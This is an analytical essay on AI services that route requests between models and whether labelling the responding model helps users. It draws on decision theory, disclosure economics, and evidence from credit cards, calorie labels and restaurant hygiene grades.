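# Does telling users which AI model is responding actually inform them?

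## How AI services choose a model and what they tell users

Model disclosure means telling users of an AI service which model produced an answer. It matters more now because many services choose the model for each message, and some replace the model a user has picked. Companies disclose the model in menus, labels, notices and technical documents. Judging whether these disclosures inform users requires knowing what a model's name refers to, how a service chooses a model, and where the name appears.

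### Products, models and versions

A product is what the user opens, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Microsoft 365 Copilot. A model is the trained system that answers the user's messages, and one product usually gives access to several. Models also come in versions, which are dated releases that share a name but can behave differently. In *Ask HN* (2026), a subscriber to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, posted a log that shows the product (Codex), the model (GPT-5.2) and the version (gpt-5.2-2025-12-11).

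Companies do not keep these levels apart in the names they show. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, current in late November 2026, the menu entry "GPT-6" runs GPT-6 Sol at most thinking levels (settings for how long the model reasons before it answers) and a different model, GPT-6 Astra, at the Pro level. The entry does not mention "Sol". Google did the reverse in early 2026, as 9to5Google's *Google separates, raises Gemini 3 'Thinking' and 'Pro' usage limits* shows. The Gemini app offered "Fast" and "Thinking" as separate choices, but both ran Gemini 3 Flash. In July 2026, Office Watch, a site for users of Microsoft's office software, complained that Excel and PowerPoint offered "GPT-5.6" without specifying the variant. The variants range from Sol, for complex work, to Luna, the cheapest.

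*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a comparison of OpenAI's model families, argues that OpenAI deliberately blurs the line between a model and a system. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a system made of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them, but named it as if it were a single model. Whatever the motive, the label "GPT-5" can be accurate without identifying which model answered.

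### From a message to an answer

Suppose a user pastes a contract into a chat service and asks whether one clause is enforceable. The service first combines the question with everything else the model will read: the earlier conversation, the contract, saved notes about the user, and perhaps search results. Automated safety checks, called classifiers, may then scan this material. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains that the checks on the company's most capable public models cover all of it, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

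A router is software that assigns each request to a model. *RouteJudge* (2026), a paper on testing routers, describes the aim as a better trade-off among quality, cost, delay and the needs of the task. GPT-5's router chose a model based on the type of conversation, its expected complexity, the tools it would need and any intention the user had stated. In October 2026, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare released a router that scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026).

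Routers can use such signals to choose a model in several ways. Some compare the request with earlier ones on which engineers have already tested each model. Others use a trained predictor of how well each model would perform for its price. A cascade sends the request to a cheap model first, then to a stronger one only if the first answer looks weak. The simplest method listed in *Smart routing for AI applications*, by the developer Lambert (2026), is a fixed rule that sorts requests before any model reads them.

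A router may also consider which models are available. GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection* describes a system for its coding assistant that combines an estimate of the task's complexity with live data on which models are working well. The system does not always choose again for each message. GitHub avoids switching models mid-session because it found that doing so raised costs without much gain in quality.

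The chosen model then writes the reply. For the contract question, that could be a small, fast model if the router classified the clause as boilerplate, or a slow reasoning model if it did not. The user would see the same window and product name in either case.

### The spread of routing in 2026

Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, attributed a boom in routing to worries about the cost of AI. OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to models from many companies, had 8 million users and 400 models in May, and in August the payments company Stripe agreed to buy it for more than $8 billion. GitHub announced routing by task for VS Code in May (*Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code*, 2026). In August, the app-building service Replit (*Intelligent Model Routing*, 2026) and the code editor Cursor (Mazi, *Cursor Router*, 2026) introduced similar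 features. In September, Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to Microsoft 365 Copilot and let either the user or Copilot choose the model, according to the blogger rquickenden (*New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot*, 2026).

ChatGPT has moved partly away from automatic model selection. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as a single system that switched between models automatically, and soon added manual modes after users called the routing opaque and unreliable, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In December 2025 it removed the router for free users and subscribers to its low-priced Go plan. The Decoder reported that by March 2026 the automatic setting was under a "Configure" menu. Paying users now mostly set a thinking level manually, but ChatGPT still changes models automatically when they reach certain limits.

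### Five kinds of change

Difficulty is only one reason why the model behind an answer may differ from the one a user expects.

- Routing by difficulty: Copilot gives a simple edit to a cheap, fast model and a hard bug to a reasoning model.
- Safety routing: in autumn 2025 ChatGPT moved conversations that showed signs of acute distress to models OpenAI thought better suited to them, as OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record.
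- Fallback at a usage limit: a subscriber to the $200 ChatGPT plan who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro gets GPT-5.6 Thinking instead.
- Restriction of an account: after many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may run extra checks on everything the account sends to its stronger GPT-5.6 models, and offer a weaker model to users who would rather not wait.
- Silent degradation: a service cuts the reasoning behind each answer, leaves the model's name on the screen and tells nobody.

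These categories can overlap. When a biology question to Claude Fable 5.2 fails a safety check, Anthropic's service re-runs it on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. This is safety routing because a safety check triggers it, and it is also a fallback because the user loses the model they selected. An account restriction doesn't have to change the model. OpenAI describes the retry on the weaker model as optional and says the restriction will not switch models silently. OpenAI may also temporarily limit developers' access to a model while it reviews their activity.

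Silent degradation is the hardest of the five to document because companies that practise it don't announce it. OpenAI's release notes contain a partial example. On January 10, 2026, the company shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at two settings, and by mistake at a third. It made another small cut on February 3. In a note dated February 4, OpenAI described both cuts and restored the setting it had changed by mistake. The example is only partial because OpenAI did publish the changes and gave a reason, saying that users preferred faster responses. Until then, however, users could not have learned of the changes from the model's name, which stayed the same.

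Services route requests by difficulty largely to save money. Lambert put the price of a million output tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill) at $0.50 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and $20 for Claude Opus, a fortyfold difference. These savings can reduce quality. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, its router cost a third as much as Claude Opus 5.5 but had a success rate ten points lower. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), a large comparison published in January, found that several recent routers, including OpenRouter's, did no better than always using the single best model overall, and did not reliably save money without losing performance. It also found that a router that always picked the best model for each request would have scored far higher.

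The savings do not always go to the same party. GitHub passes some on through a 10% discount for paying customers who let it choose the model. In some companies, the employer benefits because an administrator can redirect ChatGPT's automatic reasoning requests to a smaller model that uses no credits, according to OpenAI. An employee there may get a weaker model because of the administrator's decision, rather than their own or OpenAI's.

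Usage limits ration expensive models, and switching users to another model lets them continue the conversation after they reach a limit. Google's Gemini app also switches models automatically when demand for its Pro model is very high, Beebom reported in spring 2026. OpenAI used safety routing to give people in distress better replies, while Anthropic uses it to keep Fable's capabilities away from anyone building cyberweapons or bioweapons and still give most people some answer. Account restrictions address abuse that shows up over many requests and that a check on one message could miss. Silent degradation could serve any of these purposes, and it also spares the service complaints because users cannot see the change.

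### Where the model's name appears

A user might learn the model's identity in seven places. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what safeguards it added. A programming interface, or API, is the channel through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. The last column of the table is an inference from where the information appears, not a count of actual readers.

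| Place | Example | Who is likely to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model picker | ChatGPT's menu, with "GPT-6" and thinking levels | Users who open the menu, before they get an answer |
| Label on the answer | The name Claude attaches to a reply after a fallback; the name at the end of a reply from Copilot's cloud agent | Most people who read the whole reply |
| Text shown on hovering | The model name in Copilot Chat | Desktop users who know to look, or who find it by accident |
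| Switch notice | Claude's message that the model has changed | Most users present at the switch |
| The model's own reply | ChatGPT, when a user asks which model is active | Users who think to ask |
| Help pages, release notes and system cards | OpenAI's note on thinking time | Journalists, researchers, administrators, enthusiasts |
| A field in the programming interface | The "model" entry in the Codex log | Developers, and users who read logs |

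The picker is the most familiar of these, and it became less informative during 2026. In March ChatGPT replaced the model names in its picker with "Instant", "Thinking" and "Pro", and moved the versions to a second menu. By July Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat offered "Auto", "Quick response" and "Think deeper", with Claude Opus as the only named model and only for some users, as the software trainer Menard (2026) noted in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Model Picker Changed*. A picker also shows what the user requested, which may not be the model that responds. In March OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users but left it out of the picker. Similarly, free users of ChatGPT now get GPT-5.6 Luna, which nobody can select in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation.

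Anthropic's own Claude apps, where automatic switching is on by default, show a label and a notice after a fallback to another model. Developers who build on the API have to set up the fallback themselves, and their customers see a label only if the developer adds one.

*Disclosure By Design* (2026) favours systems that identify themselves as AI when a user asks directly, because companies can easily remove cues from an interface and users may ignore those that remain. Whether a system is an AI is a simpler fact than which model it is, and a model can learn it once and for all. OpenAI also relied on users asking when it described its safety routing in October 2025, writing that ChatGPT would continue to tell users which model was active "when asked". This helps only users who already suspect a change, and only if the model answers correctly.

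### Noticing, understanding and acting

Users may notice that a disclosure is there without understanding it, or understand it without acting on it. Understanding it means knowing what it implies, such as that the new model is weaker at the user's task or that the change will last. Acting on it means doing something differently, such as switching back, rewording the question, checking the answer more carefully, or leaving the service.

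Suppose a pharmacology student asks Claude Fable 5.2 about a toxin. A safety check blocks the request, Claude Opus 5 answers instead, and a notice reports the switch. The student reads the notice but can't tell from the names which model is better, and wrongly assumes it is Opus. The student also doesn't realise that the model picker will stay on Opus for the rest of the conversation. The next ten questions are about statistics, and they all go to the weaker model even though Fable would have answered them. The student noticed the disclosure but didn't understand it or act on it. A student who understood it could have switched back to Fable in the picker or turned off automatic switching. With that setting off, a blocked request pauses the conversation and lets the user choose.

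It is hard to tell from users' behaviour whether they understand which model is responding. They may know exactly what has changed and be content with the weaker model, or switch back in irritation without having understood anything. ChatGPT's usage figures are also ambiguous. Shortly after the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, The Decoder reported. Few people, then, were choosing these models by hand before the router. Perhaps they never opened the menu, or didn't understand the names in it. Or they may have known what a reasoning model was and not wanted to wait for one, which would fit OpenAI's later explanation that free users preferred the standard chat.

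## When knowing the model's name can help a user decide

Some people who never chose ChatGPT's reasoning models may have known what they were passing up. A model label would have changed nothing for them, so its value to them is zero in decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. The same theory also shows when a label has value, and how much.

### The value of information

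The value of information is how much it improves the expected result of the best choice a person can make. The expected result is the average of all possible results, weighted by probability. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, a paper in decision analysis, also describes a "buying price", the most a person should pay for the information. For someone indifferent to risk, the buying price equals the value of the information.

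The philosopher Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the formula. Suppose a label can take the values e₁, e₂ and so on, and the user can choose among acts A₁, A₂ and so on. Then:

Value = Σₖ Pr(eₖ) × maxⱼ E[U(Aⱼ) | eₖ] − maxⱼ E[U(Aⱼ)]

Here U is how good the result is for the user, and E is the expected value. In the first term, the user reads the label and picks the best act for it, and the expected results are then averaged over the labels. In the second, the user has to pick one act to cover every case. A user who reads the label could still pick that same act every time, so the first term can't be smaller than the second. The two are equal when the same act is best whatever the label. The statistician I. J. Good published this proof in 1967, and Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s.

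The proof depends on assumptions that Skyrms spells out. The information must be free, and getting it must not disturb the thing it is about. His counterexample is a film character who lights a match to make sure it is dry. The person must also interpret the information correctly and act on it sensibly. Skyrms illustrates a failure of interpretation with a prisoner whose captor implants a worm that makes him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. A user who thinks the weaker of two models is the stronger one misinterprets the model's name in much the same way.

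### A worked example

Suppose a user gets 100 answers from a service that routes between two models. The stronger model writes 80 of them and gets 5% wrong, while the weaker model writes 20 and gets 15% wrong. Missing an error is 8 times as bad for the user as having to check an answer, and checking catches every error. In this invented example, the user knows all these numbers but can't tell which model wrote an answer unless it is labeled.

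| Situation | What the user does | Cost of checking or resending | Cost of uncaught errors | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | Checks nothing | 0 | 7 × 8 = 56 | 56 |
| Label understood | Checks the weaker model's 20 answers | 20 | 4 × 8 = 32 | 52 |
| Label understood, resending possible | Resends those 20 questions to the stronger model at 0.2 each | 4 | 5 × 8 = 40 | 44 |
| Label misread | Checks the stronger model's 80 answers | 80 | 3 × 8 = 24 | 104 |

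Without a label, the user can't tell which model wrote an answer. On average 7% of answers are wrong, so the expected loss from leaving one unchecked is 0.56, which is less than a check takes. With a label, the user can check only the weaker model's answers, where the expected loss is 15% of 8, or 1.2, and skip the stronger model's, where it is 0.4. The label is therefore worth 4, or 12 if the user can resend questions to the stronger model.

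Where checking is the only option, the label does harm on average if more than one user in 13 misreads it, because a correct reading saves 4 and a misreading loses an extra 48. A user who mistakes the weaker model for the stronger one loses 104, more than the 100 lost by checking every answer with no label.

Whether the label helps also depends on how serious an error is. If an error means a loss of 5 instead of 8, an unchecked answer from the weaker model loses the user only 0.75 on average. Checking is then never worthwhile, and the user loses 35 with or without the label. (Resending would still help, reducing the loss to 29.) If an error means a loss of more than 20, even the stronger model's answers need checking, so the user checks everything and the label again makes no difference. The label may therefore be of no use to someone asking for film recommendations, who would check nothing,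 or to someone asking about a drug dose, who would check everything.

In the example, knowing which model wrote each of the 100 answers is worth the effort of 4 checks, or 0.04 of a check per answer. As a rough guide, if reading a label takes more effort than that, the user is right to ignore labels. A switch notice that appears only on the 20 answers from the weaker model can take five times as much effort to read and still break even. A help page is less useful than either. The user already knows that a fifth of the answers come from a weaker model, and still checks nothing because they don't know which ones.

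### What a label needs in order to inform

In the example, a label is useful only if it is true and the user notices it, knows how the models differ, and can act on that knowledge.

A user who overlooks the label loses 56, the same as with no label. This may be the most common failure, since few people read disclosures in other markets.

A false label can be useless or harmful. If a service shows the name of the requested model even when a different one responded, all 100 answers carry the stronger model's name and the user again checks nothing. If the service swaps the two names, the user checks the wrong 80. A true label can also be uninformative. Under silent degradation, for example, the user sees the same name in every case, so the name gives them no reason to choose differently.

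Knowing which model is better isn't always enough to decide whether to check an answer. At these prices, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 12.5%. If the weaker model erred 10% of the time, a user who read the label and ranked the models correctly would still have no reason to check. To decide whether to resend, the user needs to know only which model is stronger and that their error rates differ by more than 2.5 percentage points. Few users have figures like these for their own tasks, and a model's name may create expectations that have little to do with the actual error rates.

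A model's name is harder to interpret when the service routes questions by difficulty. The weaker model might get 4% of the easy questions wrong, while the stronger model gets 6% of the hard ones wrong. A user who treats the weaker model's name as a warning would then check the answers that are less likely to be wrong. The name is easier to interpret when the service switches models because the user has reached a usage limit, since the switch is unrelated to the question. Knowing why the model changed can matter as much as knowing its name.

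What the user can do also depends on why the model changed. If they reached a usage limit, they can wait for the stronger model or check the weaker one's work. If a safety check blocked their question, sending it again unchanged will probably trigger the same check. The label can still help with later questions, such as the pharmacology student's questions about statistics.

### The argument from silence

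Many services show no label, or only a vague one. According to an argument two economists published in 1981, customers should be able to learn from what the service leaves out.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may stay silent or be vague, but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". The buyer always assumes the lowest number consistent with the seller's statement, so the seller does best by disclosing the exact number.

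The same reasoning applies to AI services, at least in theory. Suppose three services each run a single model, and users would pay 10, 6 and 2 a month for them if they knew which model each one ran. If none of the services names its model, users pay the average, 6, for each. The service with the best model could get 10, so it names its model. Users will then pay only 4, the average of the other two, for each of those. The middle service could get 6, so it names its model too. Users can then tell that the remaining service runs the worst model, even though it hasn't named it. Economists call this unravelling.

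Grossman proves the result without assuming competition, for a monopolist whose customers buy from it only once. Such a seller has the most to gain from misleading people. If it made the same vague statement about a good product and a bad one, buyers would pay a price between what the two are worth. It would then earn less on the good product than it could by describing it exactly, so a vague statement must come from a seller with a bad product.

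Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them but not misreport them. When communication is free and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and the salesman discloses everything. If the buyer can take in only a few of the facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones.

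Both results seem to make disclosure rules unnecessary. If disclosure costs nothing, Grossman writes, "there is no role for government intervention to encourage disclosure". A law against lying would be enough, because customers would be suspicious of sellers who stayed silent, and this would lead sellers to disclose.

### Are people suspicious enough?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling stopped partway. They withheld more when they expected receivers not to be sceptical enough, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were indeed not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, unless they got repeated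 feedback.

In the worked example, a service could exploit this by labelling only the stronger model's answers. A fully sceptical user would take a missing label to mean the weaker model, check those 20 answers and lose 52, the same as with complete labelling. A trusting user would treat an unlabelled answer as an average one, check nothing and lose 56. Even a user who isn't naive might do this, because checking is worthwhile only if they are more than 75% sure that a missing label means the weaker model.

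AI users seldom get the feedback that would teach them to distrust a company's silence. A player in the experiment can learn to distrust it by finding out after each round what was withheld. A chat service that doesn't name the model seldom names it later, and a wrong answer doesn't reveal which model wrote it, because both models make mistakes. A VoxEU column on the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. For model identity, that would involve teaching people that the model can change.

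### Do the assumptions hold for model identity?

Some of the conditions for a model's name to help a user decide are met. The service always knows which model it ran, and it can add the name to an answer with almost no effort. It is doubtful that the other conditions are met.

Grossman's buyers can verify what the seller says by counting the apples or having a jeweller weigh the diamond. Most users have no comparable way to test an answer, and if they ask the model, they get another statement from the same service. A law against deception can partly make up for this if someone can inspect the company's records.

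Buyers must also realise that the seller is withholding something. Everyone knows that a closed box of apples contains some number of them, but a user who thinks ChatGPT is a single model draws no conclusion from a missing label. Milgrom calls his version of this assumption extreme, because the buyer must in effect be able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know".

The argument also works only if all buyers rank the options the same way, because otherwise there is no single worst case for them to assume. Every buyer prefers more apples, but a small model may suit a user who wants a quick reply and frustrate one who wants a careful proof. Grossman assumes that consumers are identical and acknowledges that his results are difficult to extend to many types of consumers.

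The seller's incentive also differs. Grossman's seller knows what is in the box when deciding whether to label it, and earns more for a fuller one. A chat service usually charges a flat subscription and designs one interface for millions of answers. Labels would make users expect more from the stronger model's answers and less from the weaker model's. If users know how often each model answers, these effects roughly cancel and the service gains little by labelling. If they overestimate how often the stronger model answers, labels cost the service money. This may be the most serious problem for the argument, because it applies even when every user is rational.

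Companies' behaviour doesn't fit the theory well either. If unravelling worked, only the services with the worst models would leave out the names. Yet OpenAI, which makes some of the strongest models, moved version names out of ChatGPT's main picker. Anthropic does label fallbacks in its own apps, even though the label is bad news for the user. The theory predicts this kind of candour, but a company might have other reasons for it, such as avoiding complaints.

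Grossman suggests a warranty against bad results as an alternative when quality is hard to describe or verify. If a service paid the user 8 for every uncaught error, the user in the example would no longer care which model had answered, and the service would bear the cost of using the weaker one. But it is hard to prove an error and what it cost. Users could also take less care with guaranteed answers, whereas Grossman's proof assumes that buyers can't affect the odds of failure.

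These failures weaken the case against disclosure rules, but they don't show that a rule would help. Users would still have to notice a compulsory label, understand it and find it useful. Grossman urges "extreme caution" about applying his conclusion where disclosure is costly. He also warns that a broad duty to disclose leads sellers to protect themselves by disclosing far too much, which makes the important facts harder to find. He reasons that buyers can ask for the relevant facts when these are few and specific, but he sees a possible benefit from a legal duty where buyers have no idea what to ask. A model's name is a specific fact, but a user who doesn't know that the model can change has no reason to ask for it.

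## What required disclosures achieved in other markets

Lawmakers have long required sellers to tell customers things they might not know to ask about. A mandated disclosure is a legal requirement that one party give another information meant to help them make a better decision. Lenders must state their interest rates, doctors must describe the risks of an operation, and American police must tell suspects their rights before questioning them. Some of these rules are more than fifty years old, so researchers have had time to measure what people do with the information.

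### The case against mandated disclosure

Two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, made the best-known case that disclosure rules fail. For *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, found several hundred mandates, and reviewed other researchers' studies of whether mandates work. The article appeared in a law review in 2011 and grew into a book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, in which Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that mandated disclosure "may be the most common and least successful regulatory technique in American ...".

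On their account, a mandate works only if lawmakers, disclosers and recipients all do their part, which seldom happens.

Lawmakers usually act after a scandal or a sad case, such as a family losing its house. They can see the victims but not the people a useless rule would burden, so they face pressure only to regulate. Disclosure is the easiest response because it costs the government almost nothing, leaves prices and products alone, and appeals to supporters of both free markets and individual choice. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968 by 92 votes to 0. If a mandate fails, lawmakers can always conclude that the form needs more information, so mandates grow and rarely shrink.

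People who must disclose information often can't tell what the law requires. American doctors must tell patients what a reasonable person would consider significant, but aspirin alone has more than twenty possible side effects. The safe course, as Grossman warned, is to disclose everything. A company that would rather not comply can also follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. When health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might affect treatment, and many presented them as rewards for better care. A rule requiring AI services to name "the model" would leave a similar loophole, because a menu entry such as "GPT-6" can cover two models.

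People often fail to notice disclosures, understand them or act on them. In one survey, fewer than 1% of internet users noticed websites' privacy policies. When researchers asked detainees to paraphrase parts of the police warning immediately after hearing them, only 38.5% showed a good understanding of even the easiest parts. Between 78% and 96% of suspects waive the rights that the warning describes. Some may have good reasons, but the Yale staff and students whom FBI agents questioned after a 1960s protest against the draft clearly didn't. The agents were polite and came to their homes, yet everyone they questioned waived their rights and regretted it once they learned what that meant.

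Ben-Shahar and Schneider conclude that required disclosure is itself defective, because people don't want to make every important decision by collecting and weighing all the facts. Their evidence is broad, but they hold disclosure to a demanding standard. Bubb (2015) points out in *TMI?*, a review of their book, that they ask whether a disclosure equips people to understand a choice and make a well-considered decision. A calorie count that leads a few diners to order a smaller dish fails that test but may still do some good.

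### Overload and accumulation

Critics of fine print usually complain that it puts too much information in one document. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite the classic estimate that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory. American police warnings average 96 words, but the psychologist Richard Rogers estimated that people can process fewer than 75. Simpler wording helps less than one might expect, because technical terms compress complicated ideas and avoiding them makes the document longer.

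The professors' more original point is that disclosures add up. Even if each one is readable, there are too many of them. They imagine Chris Consumer, who reads every disclosure the law requires. He studies the warnings on his vitamins and his toaster, 3,350 words of terms before he looks at the sports scores, and two pages of risks before a flu shot. In the evening he falls asleep over his mortgage papers. Lawmakers didn't plan this total, because each considered only one disclosure.

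*The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, compares attention to a common pasture that each new mandate depletes a little more. Its example is a mortgage form that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau simplified and tested with good results. But borrowers taking out a real loan get that form in a stack of at least 50, which can easily exceed a hundred pages.

A model label takes only two or three words, so overload is hardly a problem, but accumulation is more serious. When every answer carries a label, the user's attention is divided between the label and everything else on the screen, and repetition makes the label easier to ignore. A user who has seen the stronger model's name on eighty answers may no longer be looking when it changes on the next. A switch notice avoids much of this repetition because it appears only when the model changes.

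### Software licences, credit cards and calories

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Some economists argue that even if most people ignore contract terms, a minority of careful buyers is enough to keep sellers honest in a competitive market, because sellers don't want to lose those buyers. Bakos and colleagues noted that courts and scholars had often invoked this minority without measuring it. Few sellers would notice losing a minority as small as the one the study found.

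A regulator might respond by making the licence more prominent. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, argues that this would work only if it got more people to read the licence and changed the decisions of those who did. In her data on software shoppers, more prominent licences attracted almost no extra readers, and the few people who read them were as likely to buy when the terms favoured the seller as when they didn't.

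Credit cards offer a better test of a short, relevant disclosure. Since February 2010, the US CARD Act has required monthly statements to show how long it would take to clear the balance with minimum payments, and what that would cost. Statements must also show the monthly payment that would clear the balance in 36 months. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (2015), Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues measured the effect using records of 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks. The law covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, which otherwise work in much the same way, so the economists compared how repayments on the two kinds of card changed when the rule took effect.

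The share of customers paying roughly the 36-month amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from a base of 5.3%. Even if everyone who changed came from the 35% or so of customers who had been paying more slowly, only about one in 90 of that group responded. To find the most the disclosure could have saved, Agarwal and colleagues assumed that each customer who changed would otherwise have paid nothing that month. That gives savings of at most $24 a year for each of those customers and $57 million a year for the whole country.

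The same law also barred banks from charging customers for exceeding their credit limit unless the customer had agreed to such fees in advance, and most late fees fell to $25. These fee limits saved customers an estimated $11.9 billion a year, about 200 times the upper estimate of what the disclosure saved them. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks recovered the money through higher interest, although they could not rule out a partial recovery.

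Many banks put the new figures only in the monthly statement, which people who bank online rarely open. The study's comparison therefore measures what the rule achieved, but may understate how much the figures affected customers who saw them. A rule requiring model labels could have the same problem, because a service can comply by putting the information where few people look.

Calorie labels do slightly better. Cochrane's *Can calorie (energy) labelling change people's selection and consumption of food*, a systematic review published in January 2025, covers 25 studies, most of them in restaurants, cafeterias and supermarkets. In 16 randomised studies with 9,850 people, labels reduced the calories people selected by 1.8%. For a 600-calorie meal, that is 11 calories, or about two almonds. Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as high. Labels may also have reduced the calories people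 ate by 5.9%, but Cochrane has little confidence in that figure because it comes from eight smaller studies, most of them short and done in laboratories.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider say that diners who order less from a labelled menu are still hungry and eat more between meals. Short laboratory studies can't show whether this happens. The Cochrane review is also limited because its main search ended in August 2021, and an expert commenting for the Science Media Centre noted that it leaves out several recent studies. Still, the labels do affect what people order, and Cochrane's reviewers think this could matter for public health because so many people see them. The same reasoning could justify a model label that helps each user only slightly, if users who don't care can ignore it without effort.

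### The restaurant grades of Los Angeles

For years the standard example of a successful disclosure was Los Angeles County's letter grades for restaurant hygiene, introduced in January 1998 on cards that customers could see. In a 2003 study, the economists Phillip Leslie and Ginger Jin reported that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5% and reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20% compared with the rest of California. They also reported that customers started to care about hygiene. A restaurant's score had made no difference to its revenue before, but with the cards an A raised revenue by about 5%.

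The last result, the illness figure, had the widest influence. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted grades, and that officials or commentators cited the figure in 61% of the debates the researchers identified. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once called the grades an "emblem of simplification".

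Ho and colleagues began to doubt the figure while planning a randomised trial of grades in Seattle. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness varied so much by chance that even a 20% fall would have been hard to detect in the trial. To find out why the effect had been so clear in Los Angeles, they extended the original five years of hospital records to 26 years and added decades of data on reported illnesses.

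The longer records show that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history struck southern California in the mid-1990s. The outbreak, apparently caused in large part by contaminated eggs from a single ranch, was subsiding when Los Angeles introduced the grades. Reported salmonella cases fell by 20% in Los Angeles in 1998, but by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the original statistical model to the other southern counties, as if those had introduced grades in 1998, it produced "effects" as large as the one in Los Angeles. They also found that the model wrongly assumed that foodborne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When they dropped that assumption and compared Los Angeles with its southern neighbours, the effect disappeared.

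Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their conclusion in their reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They agree that the fall in Los Angeles cases is pronounced only when compared with central and northern California, and is insignificant when compared with the rest of southern California. They suggest this may be because the grades also improved hygiene in nearby counties. That is hard to reconcile with the data from Orange County, where cases were already falling in 1996, two years before the grades, and fell faster than in Los Angeles in 1998.

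It is therefore unknown whether the grades prevented any illness. Ho and colleagues say in an earlier version of their paper that better research designs lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect. They did not re-examine the other two findings, on scores and revenue. The rise in scores is ambiguous because inspectors may have become more generous. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group that favours such grades, reports some evidence that they did. The revenue result still stands, and it is the most useful of the three for judging whether people act on a disclosure.

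### Fitting the information into a routine

*Full Disclosure*, a 2007 book by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil of the Transparency Policy Project, explains such results by arguing that disclosure works when it fits into what people on both sides already do. A diner looks at a restaurant before going in, so a grade card in the window takes no extra effort to read, and the diner sees it while there is still time to go elsewhere. The owner already tracks sales, notices if a B drives customers away, and cleans the kitchen in response.

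Ho and colleagues object that the three chose restaurant grades as their model case based only on the Los Angeles evidence. But the theory doesn't depend on the illness figure, because it is mainly about whether people use the information, and a San Francisco project supports that part. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes how researchers worked with the city and the review site Yelp to show hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages, which people were already using to decide where to eat. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell 12% relative to the others. The researchers then added an alert that appeared only for restaurants with poor conditions, and intentions fell a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get another.

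Of the disclosures in these markets, the alert is most like a switch notice because it appears where people make the decision, and only when something is wrong. Unlike most switch notices, it also includes a clear verdict.

### Critics of the thesis

In 2015 The Regulatory Review, an online publication about regulation, ran a series of essays on Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book. Several contributors thought the book went too far. One asks what is wrong with fuel economy figures or the Energy Star label on efficient appliances, and says the book confuses disclosures required by law with the boilerplate that companies write to protect themselves, such as Apple's terms for iTunes. The same objection applies to the software licences, which show how few people read an optional legal text but are weaker evidence about a short notice that a regulator has designed.

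In *Response to Disclosurites*, published in The Regulatory Review, Ben-Shahar and Schneider say they never claimed that all disclosure must fail. They don't object to laws against fraud, published ratings, or reports that companies send to the government. They criticize mandates that require one party to inform the other, where they say the failures far outweigh the few modest successes. They also doubt that food labels help less literate people, who need help most. The Cochrane review can't settle this because 18 of its 25 studies involved mainly well-off groups.

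Without mandates, customers would depend on what sellers choose to reveal. In 2011, according to Jin's essay in The Regulatory Review, Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants decide whether to post their hygiene grades. Only 57.6% of inspections led to a grade online, and 48% of the restaurants that withheld their grades had an A. If unravelling worked as Grossman described, all of those A-grade restaurants would have posted their grades. Customers who took a missing grade as a bad sign would have been wrong about half the time.

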